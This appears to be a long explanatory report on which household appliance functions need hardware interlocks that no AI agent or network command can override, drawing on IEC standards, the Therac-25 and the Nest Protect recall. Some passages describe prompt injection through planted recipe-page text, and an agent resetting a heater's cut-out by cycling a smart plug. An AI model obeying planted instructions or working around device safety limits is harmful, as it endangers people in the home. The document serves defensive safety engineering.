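# Which household device actions should be hard-interlocked beyond any AI controller's reach

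## How an appliance separates control from protection

Many household appliances now take commands over a network. An owner can preheat an oven from a train, and an AI agent (a system built on a language model that chooses and issues device commands itself) can do this for the owner. Agents can also operate boilers, garage doors, locks and small robots. Most wrong commands do no harm, but some can injure people through heat, moving doors or hot water under pressure, and there may be nobody in the room to notice.

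Engineers have long guarded against controllers that go wrong by building a limit into the device that works whatever the controller does. A hard interlock is a limit of this kind, enforced by hardware or protected firmware (software stored on the device itself), that no network command can change or bypass. Hard interlocks cost money, sometimes trip when nothing is wrong, and take away flexibility that owners may want, so the practical question is which actions need one. An electric oven is enough to introduce the vocabulary and arithmetic for answering it.

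### Two circuits in one oven

A device's control function is the part that does what the user or agent asks. In an oven, this is the thermostat loop. When a cook sets the oven to 200 °C, a sensor measures the temperature in the cavity and a control board compares the reading with the setting. Below 200 °C, the board closes a relay so that current flows through the heating element; above 200 °C, it opens the relay.

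If the relay contacts weld together, a familiar fault in parts that switch heavy currents, the board still reads the temperature correctly and sends the signal to open, but the element keeps heating. A thermal cut-out stops the rise by breaking the heating circuit when the temperature it senses passes a fixed value. It is often a small bimetal disc, wired in series with the element, that snaps over at, say, 300 °C and pulls its contacts apart. The cut-out is the oven's protective function, the part that prevents harm when the control function fails or is misused. The European standard for temperature-sensing controls, CENELEC's *EN IEC 60730-2-9:2019/A1:2019* (2019), covers both the thermostats that regulate temperature and the thermal cut-outs and temperature limiters that protect against overheating.

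A demand is an occasion when the protective function is needed. The welded relay creates one, as does a sensor that has come loose and reads the temperature of the kitchen, or an agent or attacker who keeps the element on. The cut-out responds only to heat, so it works the same way in each case.

When an oven's protective cutout trips, the oven goes to its safe state, the condition a device should be in after something fails. An oven's safe state is off, but a boiler that stays off in freezing weather lets the pipes freeze, and a lock that fails shut can trap people in a fire. For some devices, then, the designer has to decide which failure is worse before choosing an interlock.

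The cut-out is also a loose limit, because its fixed value must be above the highest temperature the oven legitimately reaches. *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2018), the International Electrotechnical Commission's oven and hob standard, includes pyrolytic self-cleaning ovens, which burn off grease at several hundred degrees. A cut-out that permits the cleaning cycle permits the same heat with a tray of food inside. It protects the house and the wiring, but not the food or a plastic bowl left in the oven.

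### Where a limit can sit

The cut-out is only one of several places to put a limit. *Functional safety and IEC 61508* (IEC, 2004) defines functional safety as the part of safety that depends on equipment operating correctly in response to its inputs. A sensor in a motor's windings that switches the motor off before it overheats is an example, but insulation that withstands the heat is not, although it may protect against the same hazard. IEC gives priority to removing or reducing hazards by other means, such as inherently safe design, so the list starts with those.

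Some protection comes from an appliance's physical design. Firmware cannot raise a heating element's maximum power at the household's voltage. The temperature levels off when heat escapes through the walls as fast as the element supplies it, so a designer who picks a weak enough element can keep the maximum temperature below a dangerous level. A heated towel rail can work this way, but an oven cannot, because an element strong enough to roast is strong enough to overheat. The relief valve on a hot-water tank is also a physical protection, although it has a moving part. A spring holds it shut until the pressure passes a set value. Changing the limit set by the element or the valve takes a person in the house with tools and a different part. A valve may also scale up and stick with age.

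The cut-out is a hardwired component whose trip temperature the manufacturer fixes at the factory. After that, only someone who opens the casing can change it, for instance a repairer who fits the wrong rating or bridges the contacts with wire. How the cut-out resets matters a good deal once software runs the oven. A self-resetting cut-out closes again as the oven cools. If the relay has welded shut, the cut-out then acts as a crude thermostat, opening and closing on every cycle until its own contacts wear out. A manual-reset cut-out stays open until somebody presses a button on the appliance, which no agent can do, so the fault comes to a person's attention after one event.

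**Firmware on a separate chip.** A second processor, with its own temperature sensor and relay, can enforce rules that a bimetal disc cannot, such as "no more than 250 °C unless the door is locked". Whether this counts as a hard interlock depends on how the chip's code is updated. If new code can only be loaded through a connector on the circuit board, a technician has to visit to change the limit. If the main processor can pass a remote update (new firmware sent over a network) to the second chip, whoever controls the main processor also controls the limit.

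**Firmware shared with the control function.** In this design, a few lines in the program that runs the thermostat reject any setting above 250 °C. They block a mistaken command but don't protect against a welded relay, or a bug that freezes the program while the relay is closed. The manufacturer can rewrite the limit overnight in every oven of that model with a remote update, and so can anyone who steals its signing keys or finds a flaw that lets them run their own code. IEC explains that a control system that carries out safety functions is itself a safety-related system, and that the requirements for its most critical function apply to the whole system unless its functions are sufficiently independent. On that principle, an oven's recipe menus and Wi-Fi code would need the same rigour as its overheating limit, which is a good commercial reason to keep them apart. The international appliance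 standard has its own software classes for such cases, and its 2020 edition added requirements against unauthorised access through public networks, according to the list of changes in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2023).

A **platform rule** blocks certain commands in the smart-home service between agent and device, for example any oven setting above 220 °C. The service's operator can change the rule for all its customers at once. The account holder can often change it on a settings page, in which case anyone who steals the account password can too. The rule covers only commands sent through that service, so a command from the manufacturer's own app may bypass it.

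**The agent's own instructions** are text that steers a language model, such as "Never heat the oven above 220 °C without asking". The developer writes some of this text and the user adds to it. A stranger may also add to it through prompt injection, in which the agent reads text planted in material such as a recipe page and obeys it as an instruction. Even without tampering, an instruction makes a behaviour more likely but does not guarantee it.

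Going down this list, more people can change the limit, and each change takes less effort per home. Someone may need to succeed only once to remove a firmware limit shared by ten thousand ovens, but would have to enter every kitchen to bridge the ovens' cut-outs. Of the listed protections, only physical design, hardwired components and a properly isolated second chip can be hard interlocks. The others are still worth having because they reduce how often a hard interlock has to act.

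### The arithmetic of demands and failures

For a protective function that is seldom needed, the basic relation is a multiplication:

harm rate = demand rate × probability of failure on demand

The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that a protective function does not work when it is needed. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* reproduces the IEC's formula, h = d × PFDavg, where d is the rate of demands on the function and h is the rate at which the hazard occurs unless some other measure prevents it. The formula uses an average PFD because a component's chance of having failed changes over its life.

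Suppose, using invented numbers, that an oven's control loop fails in a way that leaves the heater on once in 100 years of use, so the demand rate on the cut-out is 0.01 a year. Suppose also that cut-outs fail silently, with their contacts stuck closed, at a rate of 1 in 1,000 a year, and that nobody tests them during the oven's 20-year life. By the end of that life, a cut-out has about a 2% chance of having failed. The average over the whole life is about 1%, which is the probability of failure on demand. The harm rate is then 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year, or one unprotected overheating in 10,000 oven-years. A million such ovens would have about 100 unprotected overheatings a year, compared with 10,000 if they had no cut-outs.

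PR electronics, a maker of industrial signal equipment, lists the interval between proof tests among the important variables in this calculation. Testing every cut-out once a year and replacing the failed ones would lower the average probability of failure from 1% to 0.05%. Process plants run such tests, but households hardly ever do, and they could not test a cut-out buried in an oven wall. The part therefore has to be reliable enough to go untested for decades.

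An AI agent affects the other term, the demand rate. The formula suits rare demands. If a badly confused or hijacked agent made the oven overheat every day, the formula would give 365 × 0.01, or more than three harmful events per oven per year, which is plainly wrong because a working cut-out would trip every time. When demands are frequent, the rate of hazardous events cannot exceed the rate at which the safety function itself fails dangerously and undetected, according to *hazardous event rate*, a post by the chipmaker Analog Devices. In this example, that limit is 1 in 1,000 a year. Once a cut-out has failed, the next demand does the damage, and further demands make little difference.

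An agent that misbehaves constantly therefore raises the harm rate at most tenfold, from 1 in 10,000 oven-years to 1 in 1,000. This limit is somewhat optimistic, because contacts wear each time they open, so a cut-out that trips daily will fail sooner than one that never trips. The limit is more useful than an estimate of the demand rate because it doesn't depend on that rate. Nobody can give a trustworthy demand rate for an AI agent, since a new model or a newly planted web page could change it overnight.

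The yearly figure leaves out the danger of a simultaneous attack. If an attacker sends the same command to a million ovens in the same hour, every oven whose cut-out has already failed could overheat. With 1% of cut-outs failed, 10,000 ovens would overheat in one evening, compared with 100 a year from ordinary faults. The ceiling still holds over the ovens' whole life, but failures that built up unnoticed over a decade would all take effect at once. Accident statistics from before remote commands don't reflect this danger, so a manufacturer who relies on them alone will set the quality of the cut-out too low.

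### When two protections share a cause

In the IEC text that Omron reproduces, the multiplication is valid only if the protective system is adequately independent of the equipment and its control system. Without that independence, the designer has to account for common-cause failures, in which one fault or attack disables two protections assumed to be independent.

If two protective channels each fail 1 time in 100 and are independent, both fail together 1 time in 10,000. If 5% of each channel's failures instead come from a cause that disables both, that cause alone makes them fail together 5 times in 10,000 (0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005). The remaining, independent failures coincide about 0.9 times in 10,000. The total is close to 6 in 10,000, about six times the rate for fully independent channels, and most of it comes from the shared cause.

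Buying better parts helps less than one might expect. If each channel becomes ten times more reliable, so that it fails 1 time in 1,000, the risk of both failing independently falls a hundredfold, to roughly 1 in a million. The risk of both failing from a shared cause falls only tenfold, to 50 in a million, and now makes up nearly all of the total. After that, money is better spent on separating the channels than on improving their parts. Part 6 of the IEC's functional safety standard (IEC, 2010) gives a method for quantifying this effect, but only for hardware.

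An oven's control and protection channels can fail together from ordinary causes. If a firmware limit and a thermostat act through the same relay, neither works once that relay welds shut. Two sensors on the same bracket both read low if the bracket falls off, and two chips on one power supply can both fail in a surge. The channels can also share a specification error. If two teams both assume that 300 °C is safe for a housing that softens at 280 °C, the housing can soften even though both channels work as designed.

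The 5% does not apply to attacks, because it describes how often random faults coincide, and an attacker chooses the fault. If one remote update can rewrite both the thermostat program and the limit that guards against it, that update creates the demand and removes the protection. The probability of failure on demand is then 1, and the harm rate equals the rate of successful attacks. The definition of a hard interlock therefore depends on what a network command can reach, not on reliability.

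### Integrity levels

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for safety functions that electrical, electronic or programmable systems carry out. Every requirement specifies what the function must do and how certain it must be that the function will work. In IEC's example, a rotating blade sits under a hinged cover. When someone lifts the cover by 5 mm or more, the safety function must cut power to the motor and apply a brake that stops the blade within one second. The required certainty is given as a safety integrity level (SIL), which is SIL 2 in this example. The level needed rises with the severity of the possible injury and with how often people are exposed to the hazard.

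There are four levels. PR electronics gives the numerical bands, and Pepperl+Fuchs, which makes industrial sensors, puts the lower ones into plain words.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand (low demand) | In plain words | Dangerous failures per hour (high demand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | up to 1 failure in 10 demands | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | up to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000,000 |
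| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | up to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | up to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

Low demand means no more than one demand a year. The IEC text in Omron's *What Is The Difference Between Low Demand Mode Of Operation And High Demand Or Continuous Mode Of Operation?* says that above that rate, the measure changes to dangerous failures per hour. Some functions work continuously. Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?* gives the example of a furnace's burner control, which keeps the equipment in its safe state all the time, so its failure leads to the hazard unless something else intervenes. The invented cut-out above, at 1 failure in 100, is at the most reliable end of SIL 1. An agent that tripped it every week would take it out of the low-demand category, even though the oven itself was unchanged.

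The levels have limits as a guide to household devices. Ovens are not normally assessed under IEC 61508, because the appliance standard, in the edition that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted in 2024, takes precedence over generic standards on the same subject. The SIL bands are therefore useful here as a scale, not as ratings that ovens are expected to carry. The failure probabilities also count only random hardware failures, according to Analog Devices' *Hardware Reliability Metrics*. Software does not wear out. Its faults are present from the start and appear whenever an input triggers them, so component failure rates do not cover them.

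The larger gap in IEC 61508 is sabotage. IEC's 2004 guide put precautions against unauthorised persons outside the standard. The second edition, from 2010, is still current, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third. IEC's draft of that edition clarifies the scope on artificial intelligence and security, but beyond the hazard and risk analysis it still sets no requirements against malicious action and refers readers to separate security standards. A high integrity level is therefore evidence about wear and breakage, and a separate assessment is needed to establish whether an attacker can reach the function.

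IEC's guide contains an argument for keeping the final safeguard simple. Electronic safety systems are usually too complex for anyone, in practice, to identify every way they might fail or test everything they might do. IEC distinguishes low-complexity systems, in which every component's failure modes are well defined and an engineer can fully determine how the system behaves under a fault. Its example is a few limit switches that cut the power to a motor. A bimetal cut-out in series with a heating element is at least as simple.

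### The Therac-25

The best historical evidence for independence comes from the Therac-25, a radiation therapy accelerator made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) that could treat patients with either electrons or X-rays. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) pieced together its history from lawsuits and the files of US and Canadian regulators. Hospitals installed eleven Therac-25s, and six patients received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

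The Therac-25's predecessor, the Therac-20, also had a computer, but it only added convenience to hardware that could work without it. Independent circuits monitored the scanning of the electron beam, and mechanical interlocks guarded the rest of the machine's operation. For the Therac-25, AECL moved much of this work into software and decided not to duplicate all of the hardware protections.

In March 1986, an operator of a radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, then corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen within about eight seconds. The machine also took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and because of a programming error the software detected edits only during the first part of that time. The screen showed the corrected prescription, but only some of the equipment had been positioned for the new entry. Other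 settings still matched the old one, and the program apparently had no check for such a mismatch. The prescribed dose was 180 rads. Later simulations put the actual dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, delivered in less than a second, while the console displayed an underdose. The patient died five months later. In April, the same keystrokes led to an overdose that killed a second patient in three weeks.

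The Therac-20 had the same error. Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre at the University of Chicago, had noticed that fuses blew and breakers tripped on his Therac-20 whenever a new class of students started using it, sometimes three times a week, and then not again for months. After the news from Tyler, he experimented and found that the students' unusual ways of editing a prescription triggered the bug, but the machine's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on. In the terms used above, the students were producing demands at a high rate and the hardware was meeting them. The Therac-25 had no such circuits, so its only protection against the same demand was the program that had caused it.

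The two machines differed in other respects, and nobody counted the trips on all the Therac-20s in use, so this was not a controlled experiment. But the link between the keystrokes and the blown fuses is direct, and safety arguments can rarely draw on the same fault in two machines, one with independent hardware protection and one without.

Because the Therac-20's interlocks worked, nobody recognised the bug for years, and AECL reused Therac-20 routines for the electron mode of the Therac-25. A protective function that works silently can leave a defect in place for the next model, which may not have the same protection. An appliance should therefore record every trip of its cut-out, and somebody should investigate why it tripped.

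The overdose at Yakima, Washington, in January 1987 had a different cause and is a closer parallel to a firmware limit in a modern appliance. The software checked the position of the equipment, but only when a counter was not zero. The program added one to the counter on every pass. Because the counter could not go above 255, it returned to zero on every 256th pass, and the program skipped the check. The operator gave the "set" command during one of those passes. The patient was prescribed 86 rads and may have received 8,000 to 10,000.

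AECL's 1983 safety analysis put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, and the wrong mode at 4 in a billion. Leveson and Turner found no justification for either figure, and the analysis left out residual software errors. In September 1985, after an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL modified some switches and wrote that its hazard analysis showed an improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude", but more overdoses followed in Yakima and Tyler.

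In *The Therac-25*, a look back after thirty years, Leveson (2017) concludes that specific software flaws that lead to serious losses cannot be assessed probabilistically. In every software-related accident she had investigated or read about, someone had used a probabilistic assessment to persuade decision makers that the accident could not happen. This objection to the formula above invalidates any failure probability that a manufacturer assigns to firmware, but it applies much less to a figure for a bimetal disc, because engineers can test thousands of discs. Leveson advises designing for the worst case. For a household device, that means assuming the controller will some day issue the worst command it can, and then asking what inside the device would stop it.

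Some hospitals already worked this way. The clinic in Vancouver, for example, had added its own interlock to check the current in the electron gun. AECL called it redundant, but the other users disagreed. In February 1987 the US Food and Drug Administration told AECL that a hardware interlock on the equipment's position appeared necessary. AECL eventually added one, along with a circuit that stops the beam after a single excessive pulse, independently of the software. The practice that led to the accidents continued. Leveson reported in 2017 that manufacturers of medical devices, aircraft and weapons systems still often replace hardware interlocks with software, and that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

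## The international appliance standard's rules for remote commands and updates

Manufacturers in much of the world build household appliances to a national version of the general safety standard, IEC 60335-1. It has had rules on remote operation since 2006 and on network access since 2020, so it is the natural place to look for limits that no command can change. IEC sells the text, but the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the sixth edition (2020) unchanged, so its version shows the international wording.

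### A general part, product parts and components

Part 1 contains the rules common to all appliances. Each product type, such as ovens or storage water heaters, has a "part 2" that adds to those rules or changes them. IEC permits the sixth edition of Part 1 only in combination with parts 2 based on it, so a new general rule applies to ovens only after a committee has revised the oven part. In Britain, the British Standards Institution is keeping the older edition current until all the parts 2 that go with it have been withdrawn. A new kettle and a new oven may therefore follow different network rules.

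IEC 60730 covers the automatic controls inside appliances, such as thermostats, cut-outs and timers. The Bureau of Indian Standards text sets a minimum number of operations that the manufacturer must declare for each. The minimum is 10,000 for a thermostat, 300 for a self-resetting thermal cut-out, and 30 for most manual-reset cut-outs. The low numbers for cut-outs make sense if they seldom have to act. An agent that tripped a self-resetting cut-out every day would reach 300 operations in ten months. Many cut-outs last longer, but the standard doesn't require them to.

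The definition of manual resetting also leaves a gap in smart homes, because it includes disconnecting the appliance from the mains. Some cut-outs stay open only while the appliance has power, and close again once it has been unplugged and has cooled. If a heater with this kind of cut-out runs from a smart plug, an agent can reset the cut-out with nobody in the room by switching the plug off, letting the heater cool, and switching it back on. A cut-out that has to be reset with a button on the casing avoids this.

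### Testing an appliance with a fault in it

A test laboratory runs the appliance normally and measures how hot its parts get, then repeats the run with faults. For a heating appliance, the tester short-circuits the control that limited the temperature in the normal run and lets the appliance run until a manual-reset cut-out trips or the temperature levels off. The appliance must not give off flames, molten metal or dangerous amounts of gas. IEC's 2006 amendment added a test in which the tester short-circuits the relay contacts, reproducing the welded relay described earlier.

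The tester normally introduces one fault at a time. If an electronic circuit provides the protection, the tester also disables part of that circuit and repeats the overheating test if the appliance still runs. A manufacturer therefore cannot rely on an electronic limit that might fail unnoticed and leave the heater unprotected.

One of the fault conditions requires the tester to consider every signal a failed microprocessor could send, which comes close to Leveson's advice to assume the worst of the controller. That would cover nearly anything an agent could make the chip do, but the condition applies only where the tester cannot assess the circuit by other methods, and the manufacturer can exclude a signal by showing that it is unlikely. An attacker may choose a signal that is unlikely to occur as a random fault, so evidence about component failures should not be enough to exclude a signal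 for a connected appliance.

### Software classes A, B and C

Earlier editions sorted software by what happens when it fails. IEC's interpretation sheet of February 2007 on clause 22.46 gives the rule:

- **Class A** is software used for ordinary functions.
- **Class B** is required where a software failure would be hazardous only in the presence of another fault.
- **Class C** is required where the software failure alone would be hazardous.

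An oven may have a thermostat program and a separate bimetal cut-out. If the program freezes with the heater on, the cut-out breaks the circuit, so the program is class A.

In the second oven, the manufacturer has replaced the bimetal disc with a program on a second chip, which opens its own relay at 300 °C. If that program fails, the thermostat still regulates the heat, and the oven overheats only if the thermostat or its relay then fails. The program on the second chip is class B.

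The third oven has one chip and one relay, and a single program both regulates the temperature and enforces the limit. If the program freezes with the relay closed, the oven overheats even if nothing else has failed, so the program is class C. The thermostat code could be identical to the first oven's, but it is in a higher class here because the manufacturer removed a cheap metal disc.

The sixth edition dropped the class letters and refers instead to two tables of faults that protective software must control. Table R.1 corresponds roughly to class B and Table R.2 to class C. For a processor register that sticks at one value, Table R.1 accepts a periodic self-test. Table R.2 has more demanding options, including a second processor that compares its results with the first's. For permanent memory, Table R.1 covers single-bit errors, while Table R.2 requires coverage of 99.6% of all information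 errors. Clause 22.46 now requires only the Table R.1 measures, so a committee that wants the stricter set for a product has to write it into that product's part 2.

Annex R, which contains these tables, also regulates how manufacturers write and change protective software. They must protect safety-related code and data from alteration by the user. Before changing the code, they must list the hazards the change may affect, analyse its effect on safety and plan new tests. These rules are useful for controlling manufacturers' mistakes, but they don't apply to software with an ordinary function, which normally handles an agent's commands. An oven program can carry out a foolish command correctly, without any software fault.

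### From a telephone command to a "service"

The 2006 amendment defined remote operation as control by a command that someone can give from out of sight of the appliance, by means such as telecommunications, sound controls or bus systems. The definition excluded ordinary infra-red remote controls. The amendment also added four rules, which the sixth edition retains.

Under the standard, an oven accepts remote operation only after someone sets a control on the oven itself to the remote setting, a step called local enabling. The oven must show that it is in that mode, and the cooking time must be set before it can start. Controls on the oven take priority over remote ones, and the oven must have a stop switch that is easy to see and reach.

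The general rules leave much to the product committees. They set no time limit on local enabling, so an owner could leave the control in its remote position for years. They require a duration but set no maximum, and they don't prevent an agent from choosing the duration itself or starting another cycle when the first one ends. They don't require anyone to check what is in the oven. The part 2 for cookers has its own provisions on some of these points.

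Appliances that can run continuously, automatically or remotely without causing a hazard are exempt from the local-enabling and stop-switch rules for remote operation. IEC's examples include refrigerators, air conditioners, fans, storage water heaters, and the motors that move doors, gates, windows and shutters. The list has hardly changed since 2006. The exemption may be reasonable for an appliance that keeps doing its normal job, but the same reasoning doesn't cover a controller that keeps changing the settings. Exempting doors also relies on other protections against trapping people, for which the United States has a separate rule.

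The sixth edition widened the definition of remote operation to control by remote communication. Remote communication means data passing between the appliance and an "entity", which the Bureau of Indian Standards text defines as a "person, device, appliance, product, or service". This plainly covers an AI agent, at least as part of a service. But no clause distinguishes a service that passes on a person's command from one that chooses its own, so the same rules apply whether an owner taps "start" or an agent decides to run an oven's cleaning cycle.

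According to the introduction to IEC's consolidated edition, an appliance that follows the text may still fail the standard's safety principles if it has other features that reduce safety. A laboratory could cite this provision to reject an oven sold with an unsafe AI agent. But the provision specifies no test, so two laboratories could reasonably disagree about whether the same oven complies.

### Annex U and the difference between a limit and a command

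Annex U, new in 2020, deals with access through public networks. Its definition of "public" is broad and includes home Wi-Fi, because radio signals don't stop at the walls. The annex requires these measures, among others:

- The appliance must authenticate the other party with cryptography, and establish that it has permission, before remote communication starts.
- The manufacturer must keep communication software in separate modules from the software needed for safety.
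- The appliance must detect incomplete or corrupted messages, and values outside the expected range.
- Safe operation must not depend on the remote connection.
- The person responsible for the appliance must permit each software installation, but may turn on automatic updates.

The last of these doesn't require the person to give permission at the appliance. An agent with access to the owner's account may be able to give the permission itself.

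*IEC 60335-1, Ed. 6, Annex U*, a guide from the testing and certification company UL, notes that the annex does not list acceptable cryptographic techniques. Manufacturers have to choose one with no known weaknesses, and that choice may become outdated over an appliance's fifteen-year life.

Annex U applies to fewer appliances than its title suggests. Under clause 22.62, an appliance must meet the annex if a remote connection can carry software or data on which compliance with the standard depends, such as a constant or timer that limits the temperature. The clause also applies if poor separation could let other downloads interfere with such software. IEC's examples of changes that do not affect compliance are a new fan speed, a different temperature setting on an air conditioner, and a command to open or close a driven part. If an appliance accepts only commands like these, and its safety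 software is properly separate, the clause doesn't require it to authenticate the sender.

The clause therefore protects limits from tampering but covers ordinary commands within those limits much less thoroughly. This is defensible if the limits make every permitted command safe, as they probably do for a fan. An oven's cut-out has to tolerate the heat of the cleaning cycle, so many harmful commands fall within its limits.

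Appliances whose safety measures are all independent of software are exempt from the clause. Manufacturers therefore have a commercial reason to fit a bimetal cut-out, which spares them the Annex U assessment. As a result, the standard can provide the least protection against a stranger remotely turning on the ovens that are best protected against overheating.

Authentication also does little to stop a hijacked agent. Annex U's table of threats includes the "masquerade", in which an unauthorised user makes a false message look authentic. But after a prompt injection, the message comes from the owner's own agent, with the owner's credentials, over an encrypted connection. A range check would reject an oven setting of 900 °C, but it would accept 250 °C even if there were a tea towel in the oven.

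### The 2025 amendment

IEC published Amendment 1 to the sixth edition of IEC 60335-1 on 31 October 2025 and recommends that countries adopt it 12 to 36 months after publication. According to *Issued Amendment IEC 60335-1:2020/A1:2025* (2026), by the Slovenian test house SIQ, one of the amendment's main subjects is software architecture meant to protect safety functions from errors and interference elsewhere in the appliance.

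IEC's preview of the amendment includes new definitions of partitioning, software separation and safety-related software. Separation can be physical, with different microprocessors on independent hardware, or virtual, with separate routines, dedicated memory, and timing and error checks on one microprocessor. Either is an acceptable way to stop a bug in the recipe menu from corrupting the temperature limit. But only physical separation can make that limit a hard interlock, because anyone who can replace all the firmware on a shared chip can also replace the partition.

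The free preview ends before the new wording of Annexes R and U. The contents list of the consolidated edition shows a new figure with examples of software separation and a new table of partitioning principles. It also shows that the table of measures against unauthorised access has been retitled from "Examples of acceptable measures" to "Acceptable measures". This may mean that IEC has turned suggestions into a closed list, but the title alone is not enough to confirm this. None of the new definitions in the preview concerns a controller that chooses its own commands.

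### Why updates decide what is out of reach

An update may be able to change a temperature limit stored in firmware even if no command in the appliance's app can. Whether the limit is beyond an AI controller's reach depends on what the update can write, who can issue it and how the appliance checks it.

Annex U requires an appliance to check a manufacturer's update for corruption during transmission and for compatibility with the appliance model. That clause doesn't mention digital signatures. A checksum, a number calculated from the file, can reveal accidental damage, but an attacker who alters the file can calculate a new checksum to match. With a digital signature, the manufacturer signs the file with a secret key and the appliance checks it with a matching public key, so an attacker without the secret key can't produce a valid signature for an altered file.

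The annex's other requirements protect the connection that carries the file, which is weaker than signing the file itself. If an attacker breaks into the manufacturer's update server and swaps the file, the appliance receives the wrong firmware over a properly authenticated connection. A signature made with a key kept off that server would expose the swap. The appliance should also refuse older versions, because an old file with a known flaw still has a valid signature.

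Signing restricts who can change the limit to those who hold the key. It doesn't make the limit unchangeable, and the manufacturer can still sign a mistake. Two designs go further:

**The separate chip with no update path** is the isolated second processor described earlier. It accepts new code only through a connector inside the casing, and it stays out of an AI controller's reach only if the manufacturer also disables any factory programming link between the two chips.

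**Parameters that cannot be rewritten.** An oven's maximum temperature is stored in memory that can be written only once, at the factory, or set by a circuit's fixed wiring. The part that reads the maximum and cuts the heat must also be unchangeable. If an update can replace the program that compares the oven's temperature with the maximum, the new program could allow higher temperatures.

With either design, nobody can correct a mistake remotely. If the fixed limit is too high, a technician has to visit every owner's kitchen, or the owners have to send their ovens back.

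### The Nest Protect recall

Smoke alarms have their own standards, but they raise the same design question as other household appliances. Nest Labs sold a connected smoke and carbon monoxide alarm, the Nest Protect, with a feature called Nest Wave that let owners silence it by waving a hand beneath it. The feature was meant for nuisance alarms, such as those set off by burnt toast. In April 2014, Nest stopped selling the alarm because its tests had shown that the feature could turn on unintentionally and delay the warning in a real fire.

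In May the US Consumer Product Safety Commission announced a recall of about 440,000 alarms, with no reported injuries. For most owners, Nest carried out the recall by sending an update over the internet that disabled the wave feature. Alarms that were not online had to be connected first.

The update was good for safety because many owners ignore recall letters, and taking an alarm down from a ceiling is a nuisance. But it also showed that the manufacturer could remotely change whether alarms could be silenced in hundreds of thousands of homes. A faulty or malicious update could have added a way to silence them through the same route.

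The original fault arose because a convenience feature could control a protective function. A digital signature would not have helped, since no attacker was involved and the feature was the manufacturer's own. A better design would keep the detection threshold and the sounder in a part that updates cannot change, and put the silencing feature in ordinary firmware with a fixed limit. The feature might, for instance, quiet the alarm for a few minutes but never at high smoke levels. Nest could then have withdrawn the feature remotely without having the power to disable the alarm.

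The same asymmetry could work in an oven. An update could lower the maximum temperature but never raise it above a value fixed in hardware. The manufacturer could then respond quickly to a newly discovered danger, and an attacker with a stolen key could do no worse to the limit than set it too low for cooking. This suits devices that are safe when off, but an attacker who can only lower the limit can still do damage with a boiler in winter.

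### What European law adds, and when

European Union law partly fills the gap on remote commands. UL's guide refers manufacturers to the Radio Equipment Directive for privacy matters that Annex U leaves out. Since 1 August 2025, cybersecurity requirements under that directive have applied to radio equipment that can communicate over the internet, including most Wi-Fi appliances. Manufacturers must prevent harm to networks, protect personal data where the device handles it, and protect against fraud where the device can transfer money. The access controls these requirements call for should make it harder to take over an appliance, though none of the requirements is mainly aimed at hazards such as an oven overheating on command.

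The Cyber Resilience Act is broader and covers nearly all products with digital elements that connect to a device or network. It entered into force on 10 December 2024. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours. The main requirements apply to products placed on the market from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to assess cybersecurity risks, control access, and protect commands, programs and settings against changes the user has not authorised.

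It is less clear how the act will apply to a command from a hijacked agent, because the user authorised the agent but not the command. The appliance cannot distinguish such a command from one the user wanted, so the act cannot replace a limit inside the device, even if every manufacturer complies.

The act also requires manufacturers to handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at least five years and longer for products that people expect to use longer. Where applicable, automatic security updates must be on by default, with a way to opt out. Manufacturers can reconcile these requirements with a limit that nobody can update by keeping the networked software updatable and making the protective part simple enough to need no security updates. A bimetal disc needs none, even when the oven is still in use after the support period ends.

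## Ovens and hobs that start with nobody in the room

Ovens and hobs are dangerous in different ways, but the general appliance standard applies much the same remote-operation rules to both, and manufacturers often combine them in a cooking range.

An empty oven that starts by mistake does little more than waste electricity, because it is insulated and designed to be hot inside. IEC's 2024 standard for cookers defines normal operation for an oven as running empty with the door closed, at an average of 220 °C if a fan circulates the air and 240 °C if not. The danger comes from items left inside, such as a plastic tray or a pizza box.

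A hob heats whatever lies on it. IEC's test conditions specify a pan of boiling water for most hobs and a pan of cooking oil at 180 °C for induction hobs, so they assume that somebody has put a suitable pan in place and is controlling the heat. If nobody turns the heat down, oil can catch fire within minutes. Half a litre of oil weighs about 0.46 kg, and each kilogram takes about 2.2 kJ to warm by 1 °C. Heating the oil from 20 °C to 400 °C, roughly the temperature at which cooking oil ignites without a flame, takes about 385 kJ, and heating a 1 kg steel pan takes another 190 kJ. If 1.5 kW reaches the pan, the oil reaches 400 °C in a little over six minutes. A real pan takes longer because it loses some heat to the room, but a shallower layer of oil takes less time.

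A hob can start a fire without a pan on it. Hanks and Gorbett (2023), in *Potential Ignition Sources*, put combustible items on four types of cooktop. At the medium setting, about half the items ignited on the ceramic-glass cooktop. Items were harder to ignite on the electric coil and the cast-iron plate, but most smouldered and lost a significant amount of mass, which suggests they could have gone on to burn with a flame. Nothing ignited at that setting on the fourth, which had a temperature-limiting sensor.

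Induction hobs avoid part of this problem because they produce heat in the metal of the pan, so a tea towel on a bare hob stays cool. Under UL 858, the US safety standard for household electric ranges, an induction element must switch off when the pan has been gone for more than 30 seconds and stay off until somebody resets it by hand. It may only slightly warm a small iron bar, which stands in for a knife or spoon. A forgotten pan of oil still heats as fast as it would on any other hob.

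### Limiting the temperature of the pan

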